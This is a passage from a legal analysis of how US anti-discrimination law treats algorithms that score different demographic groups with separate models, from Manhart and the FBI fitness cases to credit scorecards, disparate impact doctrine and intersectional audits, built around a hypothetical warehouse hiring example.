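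So an employer can't justify routing by showing that it satisfies rationality. The department lost even though separate life tables predict better for both sexes than a pooled table does. The Court's "simple test" was whether an employer treats someone "in a manner which, but for that person's sex, would be different", which is a label-swap test. Beth and a man with Ana's record would each have passed on the other sex's formula, so the warehouse has discriminated against both of them, even if equal shares of women and men get interviews. Title VII allows employers to consider sex where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", but sex is unlikely to be one for sorting boxes, and the exception doesn't extend to race.

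The ruling did not require the department to refund past contributions. The Court thought pension managers could reasonably have believed the tables were lawful, and it worried about the effect of sudden rule changes on pension funds.

### Push-ups at the FBI Academy

One federal appeals court has declined to apply the simple test to physical fitness. Jay Bauer, who was training to be an FBI agent, failed the fitness test five times, the last time by one push-up. The table compares his last attempt with the minimum for each sex.

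| Event | Minimum for men | Minimum for women | Bauer's last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-ups in one minute | 38 | 35 | 49 |
| 300-meter sprint | 52.4 seconds | 64.9 seconds | 44.1 seconds |
| Push-ups | 30 | 14 | 29 |
| 1.5-mile run | 12:42 | 13:59 | 10:57 |

The FBI had tested 322 trainees in 2003 and set each minimum at one standard deviation below the average for that sex. About 84% of each sex met its own push-up standard. A district judge applied the test from *Manhart* and ruled for Bauer, because the FBI would have passed him if he had been a woman.

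In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit vacated that ruling. It reasoned that equally fit men and women perform differently, so the question is whether the FBI demanded more fitness from one sex, not just whether it required different numbers of push-ups. An employer may set different standards if they reflect physiological differences and "impose an equal burden of compliance on both men and women". The Fourth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule directly on the question, according to Levin's *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII* (2018).

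The case went back to the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, and the FBI won. In *Bauer v. Sessions*, the judge relied mainly on pass rates. Of the more than 6,000 trainees tested from 2004 to 2012, about 99% of the men and 99% of the women had passed. Bauer objected that equal percentiles would have demanded more fitness from men if the men in the 2003 study had been among the fittest 1% of men and the women only among the fittest 20% of women. The judge answered that later pass rates would have revealed the problem, but this is a weak answer because the pass rates would stay equal if later trainees resembled those in the study. His better answer was that in a large database of the general public, the 60th percentile for people in their thirties was 30 push-ups in a minute for men and 15 for women, almost exactly the FBI's standard.

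The warehouse company could similarly argue that both of its formulas require the same suitability for the job and measure it differently. But the Fourth Circuit's rule covers physical fitness standards based on physiological differences. If the women's formula gives experience a low weight because managers used to assign experienced women to routine work, the cause isn't physiological. It would be hard to extend the rule to race at all.

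The reasoning in *Bauer* may also be weak. Bauer's lawsuit included a claim under the 1991 ban on score adjustment, which has no exception for physical differences. The appeals court applied its equal-burden rule to that claim without separately analyzing the ban's wording, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch described the test for causation as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Bauer failed with 29 push-ups and would have passed with the same number if he had been a woman. But *Bostock* was about firing gay and transgender workers and did not address fitness tests.

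### Credit scorecards split by age

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers group routing in lending directly. It bars lenders from considering race or sex when they judge an applicant, but it lets them score age if the scoring system is statistically sound and applicants aged 62 or older fare at least as well as younger ones. If a lender awards points for age, the older applicants must get at least as many as the most favored younger group.

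Some lenders go further and use a different scorecard for each age band. The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains when this counts as scoring age:

| How the lender splits applicants | Does the system score age? | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| One card for people under 30, another for everyone else | No | Nothing further about age |
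| One card for people under 30, one for 30 to 59, one for 60 and over | Yes | Make sure the system does not count age against older applicants as a class |

The first lender complies because its second card covers a wide age range that includes older people. Young applicants often have short job and credit histories, so inputs that work for others may predict little for them. The second lender puts older people in a narrow band of their own and could use that card to penalize them for their age. The commentary gives no percentage for how wide the range must be. When the Federal Reserve Board issued the rule in 1996, Compliance Action's *Reg B* (1996) reported that the card with the older applicants had to include most of the people being scored.

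Earlier that year, the Board had taken a stricter approach. BankersOnline's *The Latest in Fair Lending Investigations* described a common system with one card for people aged 25 or younger and another for everyone older. If an applicant aged 62 or over failed the card for her age group, the lender had to score her on the other cards too. Suppose a 63-year-old scores 190 on the card for over-25s, where the pass mark is 200, but would score 205 on the younger card. The lender had to treat her as having passed under the earlier approach, but can reject her under the present rule.

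The earlier approach in effect required lenders to run a label-swap test for each older applicant and use the better result. It protected individuals, as *Manhart* does, but weakened the scorecards, because the younger card predicts repayment among people in their early twenties and nobody had shown that it worked for 63-year-olds. The present rule protects older applicants as a class instead, so some may do worse on their own card than they would on another. People under 62 have no comparable protection, and a lender may route a 24-year-old to a card on which she does worse than she would on the older card.

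The Bureau has just revised Regulation B without changing any of this, and the provisions on age-split scorecards remain in the commentary. It proposed the amendments in November 2025 and issued the final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal news site, lists changes to disparate-impact liability, the ban on discouraging applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. A second rule, which KPMG (2026) summarizes, concerns data on small-business lending.

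Two of the changes do affect other kinds of group routing. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose program. These programs had been one of the few lawful ways to apply separate credit standards to a group such as women. Under a new paragraph in the commentary, neutral-looking criteria are lawful unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected characteristic. A lender that chose model inputs because they raised women's approval rates could therefore break the rule, even if sex was not one of the inputs.

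### Government risk scores and the Constitution

When a government agency does the routing, it must also comply with the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not bind private companies. If the agency classifies people by race, it must pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This standard applies whether the classification is meant to help or harm a minority. Classifying by sex triggers intermediate scrutiny, which requires the classification to be substantially related to an important goal. Classifying by age requires only a rational reason.

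A sex-based rule does not pass intermediate scrutiny just because the sexes differ in the data. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's evidence was that 2% of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. That is an elevenfold difference, but the law also restricted the 98% of men that age who had not been arrested. PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool, rests on a much smaller ratio between the sexes, but the outcome it predicts is far more common. The government could also point out that PATTERN uses sex as one of many inputs, while the Oklahoma law used only sex and age.

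The best-known ruling on sex in risk scores did not settle this question. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS takes sex into account. The state said the tool only compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor. He argued that this use of sex violated his right to due process (California Courts, 2024), and he did not bring an equal protection claim.

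The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in 2016. Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often on average, so the justices found that considering sex made the tool more accurate, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). But they required future reports to warn judges that some studies had questioned how COMPAS classified minorities and that nobody had yet tested the tool in Wisconsin.

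This is nearly the opposite of *Manhart*, where an accurate generalization about women did not justify treating them differently. The cases differ partly because the Wisconsin court applied a law without Title VII's focus on the individual. The court also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). That holding makes routing hard to challenge, because a router uses sex before the judge sees the score, and the judge can then rely on the score without considering the defendant's sex.

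### Race after the 2023 admissions ruling

Separate models by race face a much higher barrier, which the Supreme Court raised further in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina because the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, race counted against some applicants, and the programs relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point. Outside admissions, the majority wrote, its precedents had recognized only two compelling interests that justify using race: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

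Predicting reoffending more accurately is not on that list. Purves and Davis defended separate tracks by race in prison risk tools by noting that the number of early releases isn't fixed. This answers one of the Court's objections, that every university place given to one applicant is lost to another, but it doesn't supply a compelling interest. A separate track for Black prisoners also scores each of them partly from the records of other Black prisoners, which a court might well regard as stereotyping.

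The ruling did not directly concern private employers, but Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that Title VII uses much the same language as the law that applied to Harvard. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held unanimously that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. A white man rejected after race-based or sex-based routing therefore has the same rights as Beth.

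Policies that don't classify individuals by race have fared better. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an admissions plan that reserved places at a selective public high school in Virginia for top students from each middle school. The staff who chose students did not know their race, although critics said the school board had adopted the plan to change the school's racial makeup. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. But the justices had warned in the Harvard ruling that universities could not do indirectly what they may not do directly, and that warning might also cover a method that tunes a model until racial outcomes match.

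### Is a race-aware model discriminatory at all?

Legal scholars who want to let developers use race to correct biased models disagree about where the legal analysis should begin. Bent assumes that a rejected applicant can easily show that race influenced the decision, because a fairness constraint built around race uses race by definition. On this view, the employer must then justify using race.

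*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers one possible justification. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because nearly everyone who qualified was white. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could do this only with "a strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Bent doubts that many employers could meet this standard. A model trained to find good employees is arguably job-related. That would be a defense against disparate impact, so the employer would have no liability to avoid.

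Bent therefore turns to the Court's older rulings on voluntary affirmative action, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). They let an employer favor an underrepresented group if there is a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job. A technology company with few female programmers could probably show such an imbalance. The plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, and it must be temporary if it reserves a set number of positions. Bent would also let employers act before any imbalance exists, if tests show that an unadjusted model would probably produce a large disparity. That would extend the law, and courts have had less reason to do so since the Harvard ruling.

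Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, as Kim describes them, make a similar argument about governments. They think that many fairness methods risk violating equal protection, but that a government could defend them by showing how its own past discrimination contributed to today's disparities and adjusting the model by a matching amount. They rely on cases about public contracts reserved for minority-owned firms. Kim objects that this path is very narrow, because statistics alone don't prove past discrimination by a government and agencies have little reason to collect evidence that could be used to sue them. But remedying specific past discrimination is one of the two interests that survived the Harvard ruling.

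Kim thinks all three wrongly assume that any use of race needs a special justification. Governments collect racial data in the census, and police circulate descriptions of suspects that include race, without passing strict scrutiny. An employer may advertise more widely to attract minority applicants, and white applicants who face more competition as a result have no claim. On her account, the law restricts deciding what happens to individuals according to their race.

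Many corrections to a model are not disparate treatment. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees worse evaluations than equally productive white colleagues. A developer who drops those evaluations from the training data takes race into account, but white applicants aren't entitled to a model that gives them an unfair advantage. The same reasoning applies to collecting more records on a small group, or to predicting patients' illnesses instead of their medical costs, which understate the needs of Black patients.

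Her most ambitious claim is that race alone doesn't determine the outcome even when a model is given a person's race when scoring them. Such a model can weigh stable housing differently for Black and white defendants, as Purves and Davis also want, so some people in both groups gain and others lose, depending on their housing. She also rejects the label-swap test as a measure of legal causation. She argues that Justice Gorsuch's advice to change one thing at a time was about human decision-makers, and that the right comparison is with what would have happened if the designer had not considered race. That is often unclear, because equally good models disagree about individuals, and removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else.

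This argument is weakest for separate models. Developers of a single model may have no obvious alternative to compare it with, but the warehouse company already uses one, and Beth can see that its other formula would have passed her. *Manhart* is another obstacle because the Court refused to let an accurate difference between groups justify treating individuals differently. Kim's article also predates the Harvard ruling, but her points about data and the choice of outcome still seem to hold, because those choices don't classify anyone when the model is in use.

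### Three designs compared

The dispute has different consequences for three common designs.

| Design | Bent's view | Kim's view | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for each group | Needs a valid affirmative action plan, and is unlawful if it weights employment tests by group | May be lawful if different things predict success in different groups | *Manhart*, because changing the label changes the result |
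| Shared model with group cutoffs | Same as above, and the plan must be temporary if it fixes the share of each group | Probably unlawful if the aim is to fix each group's share | The ban on different cutoffs for tests |
| Group-blind model trained with group data | Needs a valid plan, because the group shaped the model | Depends on how and why the developer used the group | The designer's intent, especially in lending since 2026 |

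Separate models and group cutoffs both use the protected attribute of the person being scored, so courts are likely to treat them alike, except in fitness tests. Where the inputs include a test, group cutoffs are the more obvious violation because the 1991 ban explicitly covers them, even though Lipton and colleagues proved that they are the most accurate way to bring selection rates closer together.

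The third design has the most defenders. Harned and Wallach regard it as a lawful middle course because the same finished model evaluates every applicant. Kim agrees that distinguishing training from use is a reasonable first step, but she doesn't think it settles the legal question. A developer who used racial data to find close proxies for a disfavored group, and then built a model that screened out its members, would plainly be discriminating.

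The harder case is a developer with good intentions who lets software remove or reweight inputs until the disparity disappears. Kim considers the law uncertain here. She thinks a developer is safer if each change has a reason besides reducing the disparity, for example that an input was unreliable or reflected past discrimination. Bent sees an argument that the automated process is lawful too. A company could lawfully try one neutral selection method, reject it if its results were too unequal and try another, and the software does the same thing many times quickly. But he concedes that a court might see the process as a quota.

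So the warehouse would find it harder to defend a model that favored long hair in order to hire more women than one that stopped treating the routine work managers had given women as a sign of low ability. Both might raise the number of women hired, but the company could explain the second change to a judge without mentioning that number.

### The legal cost of an open router

Plaintiffs can use a readable router as direct evidence in court. The women in Los Angeles could see the contribution rates, and Bauer had the FBI's published standards. They didn't have to prove a manager's hidden motives, and the trial judges in both cases ruled without a trial. An applicant without direct evidence usually faces a longer process. She must first present facts that suggest discrimination, the employer then offers a lawful reason, and she must show that the reason is a pretext. If the employer used a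 blind model, it can give her low score as the lawful reason.

A company that compares these risks has a reason to choose the design that is harder to audit. If the warehouse replaced its two formulas with a learned gate, no line of code would mention sex, and a rejected applicant would have to find the pattern in the gate's weights. She would also have to show that someone at the company intended the result, or bring a disparate impact claim, which the next section covers.

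Being open about group routing carries more legal risk in some settings than in others. The FBI won partly because it had kept careful records of how it set its standards and how many men and women met them. Lenders can check in advance which age-split scorecards are allowed, so they have less reason to hide the split. Regulation B also lets lenders collect information for self-tests that they otherwise may not ask for. A lender could learn this way that its model misjudges women, but it still could not add sex to the model to correct the error.

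Bent and Kim both consider it lawful for an employer to stop using a biased model for future applicants. The warehouse company could compare its two formulas, discover that the women's formula misjudges people like Beth, and replace both with a single model. That would end the disparate treatment, but it would also remove the second formula, which had let an auditor show in one step that sex affected Beth's result.

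## Can the law reach the harms that routing hides?

Beth can sue the warehouse for disparate treatment because the company chose her formula by her sex. A Black woman has a harder time suing over race. The women's formula doesn't use her race, and it is inaccurate for her only because the developer fitted it to records that mostly describe white women. Disparate impact fits her case better, since she doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company considered her race or meant to harm her. But federal agencies have been abandoning that doctrine since April 2025, and some courts have refused to let Black women sue as Black women.

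### The three steps of a claim

The Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements shut out Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's own legal advisers, sets out the steps:

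1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, Chien and colleagues report that courts typically look at two statistics. One is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest rate for any group. The other is a significance test of whether chance could easily have produced the gap. The applicant must also show that the gap is large enough to matter and that the practice caused it.

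Suppose the warehouse's software passes half of its 2,000 applicants, as follows.

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Men | 380 of 800 (47.5%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 800 of 1,600 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

Neither women as a whole nor Black applicants as a whole have a disparate impact claim here. Black women might have one, but only if a court treats them as a separate group.

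Both statistics are based on how many people pass, regardless of whether they deserved to. In the earlier example, the software was wrong about 45 of the 200 Black women. If it wrongly rejected 30 and wrongly accepted 15, their pass rate would be 7.5 points too low, and a selection-rate test might pick that up. If it wrongly rejected 23 and wrongly accepted 22, it would pass almost exactly the right number of Black women, but 22 of them should have failed, and the 23 it wrongly rejected would have no statistical case.

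### Which comparison group?

*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976) was the leading case against claims that combine race and sex discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women at its St. Louis plant before 1964. When it laid off workers in a recession, it started with the newest, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued. The judge said they could bring a claim for race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964, and he told the plaintiffs to take their race claim to a separate lawsuit. He worried that allowing combined claims would create new protected classes simply by combining existing ones. An appeals court upheld the result in 1977 on a different ground and said it did not entirely share his reasoning.

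Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that the decision let white women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's experience define race discrimination, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She also discussed *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), in which a Black woman had figures showing that men dominated the supervisory jobs. The court would not let her represent white women, because she had complained of discrimination against her as a Black woman. That left her with figures on Black women alone, and there were too few Black women for the figures to prove her case.

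Other courts have accepted combined claims. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about Asian women in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994). Both cases concerned disparate treatment. *Frappied v. Affinity Blackhawk Gaming* (2020) is closer to the warehouse's situation because it involved disparate impact. The court let women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a Colorado casino bring a claim based on sex and age together.

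A Black woman who reaches court still has to choose whom to compare herself with. The last column of the table below shows how many standard deviations the gap is from zero. The larger the number, the less likely it is that chance alone would produce such a gap. Since 1977 the Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

| Comparison group | Pass rate | Black women's 40% as a share of that rate | Standard deviations |
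|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 60% | 67% | 4.0 |
| White women | 52.5% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Everyone else | 51.1% | 78% | 3.0 |
| White men | 47.5% | 84% | 1.9 |

She fails both tests when compared with white men. Her evidence is strongest when she is compared with Black men, who have the highest rate, but the company scored them with a different formula, so that gap combines the effects of the formula and the router. A complaint about the router belongs under disparate treatment by sex.

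White women are probably the best comparison, because the same formula scored them. The 12.5-point gap then shows how the women's formula affects applicants of different races, which makes this an ordinary race discrimination claim. The company would reply that Black and white applicants pass at the same rate overall. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written test that Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate, then promoted enough Black candidates to more than make up for it. The Court let those who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals. Every candidate in *Teal* took the same test, though, so a court could distinguish the case by treating the warehouse's two formulas as one procedure.

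An explicit router helps a female applicant because it shows which formula scored whom. With a learned gate, she would have no separate women's formula to challenge. Title VII lets an applicant treat a whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, so she would probably have to compare herself with everyone else.

The 1978 guidelines did little to reveal such gaps. In official answers to employers' questions, the agencies said that employers had to compare the sexes and the races but not subgroups such as Black women. They added that an employer who seemed to be excluding a subgroup might still be discriminating.

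### A better model that the company may not be able to use

If she proves the impact, the company can easily show that the women's formula is job-related, because it makes fewer mistakes about women than a pooled model would. The case then depends on whether the company had a less discriminatory alternative.

| Option | Mistakes about 200 Black women | Mistakes about all 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
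| Women's formula for all women | 45 | 125 |
| Pooled model for all women | 32 | 144 |
| Pooled model for Black women, women's formula for the rest | 32 | 112 |

The second option helps Black women but is less accurate for women overall, so the company can say it isn't equally effective. The third is the most accurate repair in the table, and more accurate than what the company does now. But it is also the hardest to adopt legally, because it uses each woman's race to decide how to score her, which invites a disparate treatment claim from white women.

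She then has to look for a formula that ignores race but still fits Black women better, perhaps because it includes an input that explains why experience counts for more in their case. Such formulas often exist. Chien and colleagues explain that many models can predict almost equally well while producing different gaps between groups, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. But nobody has an efficient way to search for these formulas, and an outsider without the training records can't search at all.

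### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". According to *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026), he also told them to reconsider pending cases and explore whether federal law could override state protections.

The Justice Department acted first on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers schools, hospitals and other recipients of federal money. In December 2025 it repealed the part of its Title VI rules that prohibited disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people can't sue under such rules, so they can't take over the enforcement the department has given up.

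The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's revised Regulation B, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. The Bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact when supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender whose scorecards reject Black women more often now faces little risk of Bureau action without evidence of intent. It is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

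The June 2026 opinion on Title VII goes furthest in its reasoning, although it leaves the statute standing. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into making decisions by race, then reads the statute narrowly to avoid the same problem. On this reading, disparate impact is only a way of detecting hidden intent. The Office of Legal Counsel changes each of the three steps:

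- Applicants must show from the start of a lawsuit that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
- Employers need only a rational business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related.
- Applicants must produce specific evidence of an alternative that is equally effective and has less impact.

Under these rules, the women's formula would immediately pass the second step. The first step would be difficult for any rejected applicant, because she knows only her own result when she files her complaint.

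Other agencies have followed the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management removed the 1978 guidelines from its rules on federal hiring, a change that the law firm NT Lakis dates to July 31. According to Seyfarth, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is withdrawing the guidelines themselves through two separate rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported that the EEOC also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal histories.

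### What is left

None of this repeals the 1991 statute. Justice Department opinions don't bind courts, and a later administration can withdraw them. The guidelines never had the force of law. The EEOC notes in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reports. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. It adds that without the guidelines, employers lose a recognized way to show that a test is valid. A group of former EEOC leaders responded to the opinion on July 1, and the law firm Husch Blackwell reports that they consider it a risk to employers.

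According to Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC’s disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*, the EEOC has indicated that it does not intend to pursue disparate impact claims. The loss of federal enforcement still matters a great deal because an agency can demand a company's records before suing, while a private applicant usually has to file a plausible lawsuit first.

State law offers some protection. In Illinois, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. California's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which could help an applicant reconstruct the version of the formula used to reject her.

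### Does the doctrine suit algorithms?

Two essays in the *Stanford Law Review Online* in September 2026 reached very different conclusions about this. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human managers it was meant for. (Yunsieg Kim is not the Pauline Kim whose views on race-aware models appear in the previous section.)

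Their argument rests on three properties of algorithms. Algorithms are consistent, applying the same criteria to everyone, so a gap in the results is clearer evidence than a gap produced by many managers who judge differently. They are replicable, so an expert can rerun them with altered inputs or test a proposed alternative. And they are "flat", meaning there is one set of weights to examine instead of a mix of motives, habits and office politics.

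In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the women could not point to a common practice. By contrast, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a man applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. In May 2025 a federal judge called the platform's AI recommendations a "unified policy" and preliminarily approved a nationwide group action.

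Kim and Eisler also disagree with the black-box objection, because they think opacity hurts the employer's case. A plaintiff needs only the model's inputs and outputs for the first step of a claim, but an employer that can't explain its own model will struggle to prove at the second step that the model is necessary. That difficulty depends on courts keeping the stricter version of business necessity. If they accepted the Justice Department's reading, an employer could defend an unexplained model just by showing that it predicts performance.

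Routing complicates the rest of the argument, which relies on running the model on a population, sorting the results by race and measuring the gap. For the warehouse, this would give 50% for Black applicants and 50% for white ones, and so show no gap. The auditor has to sort by race within each formula, which is easy if the router is written down, but someone has to think of doing it. "Flat" describes each formula better than it describes the whole system, and a company could keep adding formulas until each scored too few people to test.

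Banks and colleagues think current doctrine is poorly equipped to deal with discriminatory AI. They agree that disparate impact is the main legal tool, but they consider the statute weak and the Supreme Court increasingly hostile to any attention to race. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court narrowed the part of the Voting Rights Act that deals with discriminatory results. The case does not change Title VII, but Banks and colleagues expect its reasoning to spread.

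They imagine an employer that tests a screening model, finds that it favors white applicants, and retrains it on reweighted data to narrow the gap. A court could treat the retraining itself as discrimination. Companies would then have a reason not to look for gaps they couldn't fix. They concede that *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters case, may not extend to retraining a model, because the city threw out results after people had spent months studying for the exam.

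They raise two further problems that apply to routing. First, the doctrine developed when removing unfair barriers usually also made decisions more accurate. A model that has learned real differences between groups may become more accurate while the gaps in its results grow, and the law gives little guidance on how to weigh selection rates, error rates and calibration against one another. Second, the law protects a fixed list of groups, but models can sort people into groups that nobody has named. A learned route that mixes older renters with people who recently changed jobs might treat its members badly, but they could sue only if the route also fell more heavily on a protected group.

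The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because one is mainly about finding a disparity and the other about fixing it. Kim and Eisler accept that a successful search for bias may create pressure for remedies that the Constitution forbids. For Black women at the warehouse, finding the harm takes one extra table, but fixing it raises the problem that worries Banks and colleagues.

### What 15 enforcement actions needed

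Fewer lawsuits have succeeded than one might expect if algorithms make such good evidence. Kim and Eisler attribute this to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm scored them, and those who do know see only their own result.

The enforcement study by Chien and colleagues supports this. They searched legal databases and agency records up to May 2025 and found 15 civil actions over algorithmic discrimination. The sample is incomplete because agency and state court records are scattered. Several cases ended in settlements, which are better evidence of what gets a company to negotiate than of what would persuade a judge.

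Public data made possible the lawsuit that borrowers filed against Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023. US mortgage lenders must report their decisions along with applicants' race and sex. A federal regulator used those reports to study racial gaps at credit unions, and the borrowers cited that research in their complaint. No such public data exists for job applicants.

Plaintiffs also had to trace the harm through a chain of scores. In Massachusetts, rental applicants sued SafeRent, whose screening score relied partly on credit scores. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower credit scores, and that SafeRent's score was unfair to people with housing vouchers, even though a voucher guarantees the landlord part of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its tool. Routing adds another step, since an applicant must find out which submodel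 scored her before she can say what was wrong with it.

Homeowners suing State Farm over its fraud checks asked whether an equally valid method would reduce the harm to Black policyholders, which is the third step of a disparate impact claim. Allstate agreed to adopt a new pricing algorithm to settle its case, but the settlement papers don't explain how it was chosen.

Companies without demographic records can estimate people's demographics, as investigators do. The Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing ads lets the company estimate users' race when it measures who sees an ad. An audit focused on Black women that also estimated sex from first names would contain errors from both estimates, which would tend to make any gap harder to detect.

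Kim and Eisler propose three ways to supply the missing evidence. They would let testers who submit invented applications sue over algorithms, as testers posing as renters already can under housing law. They would give regulators the right to see a system's results by group. And they would require companies to report those results routinely, in reports modeled on the EEO-1, the EEOC's annual workforce report.

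The EEOC is trying to abolish the EEO-1 report, which since 1966 has required employers with at least 100 workers to count their staff by job category, sex and race, with a separate column for Black women. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on July 21, 2026 to end the requirement. The EEOC (2026) published the change as a proposal, so the vote did not end the reports. The agency argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and might encourage discrimination. Commissioner Kotagal replied that employers and investigators need them for disparate impact analysis, as Seyfarth reports. Colorado will require employers to report the same information to the state from July 2027 whatever happens to the federal form, according to the law firm Littler. But the EEO-1 counts only people who were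 hired, so it misses most of the people harmed by a router's mistakes.

### Making companies count subgroups

New York City has the clearest US rule on reporting figures for intersectional groups. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate.

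In the warehouse's audit, the tables for sex and for race would show a ratio of 1.00 for every group. The combined table would show 1.00 for Black men, 0.88 for white women, 0.79 for white men and 0.67 for Black women. The company's separate reports concealed this harm, and the audit reveals it even if no one suspected it.

The rule has large gaps, however. It sets no minimum ratio, so the warehouse could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. It doesn't cover errors, age or disability, and auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. It also applies only where the tool largely replaces human judgment, which employers decide for themselves. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but an outsider can't tell which.

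A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other health care providers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, so a clinic that uses the PREVENT equations would have to consider how they use sex.

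The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it is much easier to apply to an explicit router than to a learned one. A gate that infers sex from other records would not appear on the clinic's list, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to it. The rule also does not require error rates for each group, so a clinic could list every tool that uses sex without learning that one of them works badly for older Black women.

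### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European companies often can't run an intersectional audit because they aren't allowed to hold the data. EU privacy law restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so a European warehouse could check its two formulas for women and men but would struggle to check them for Black women.

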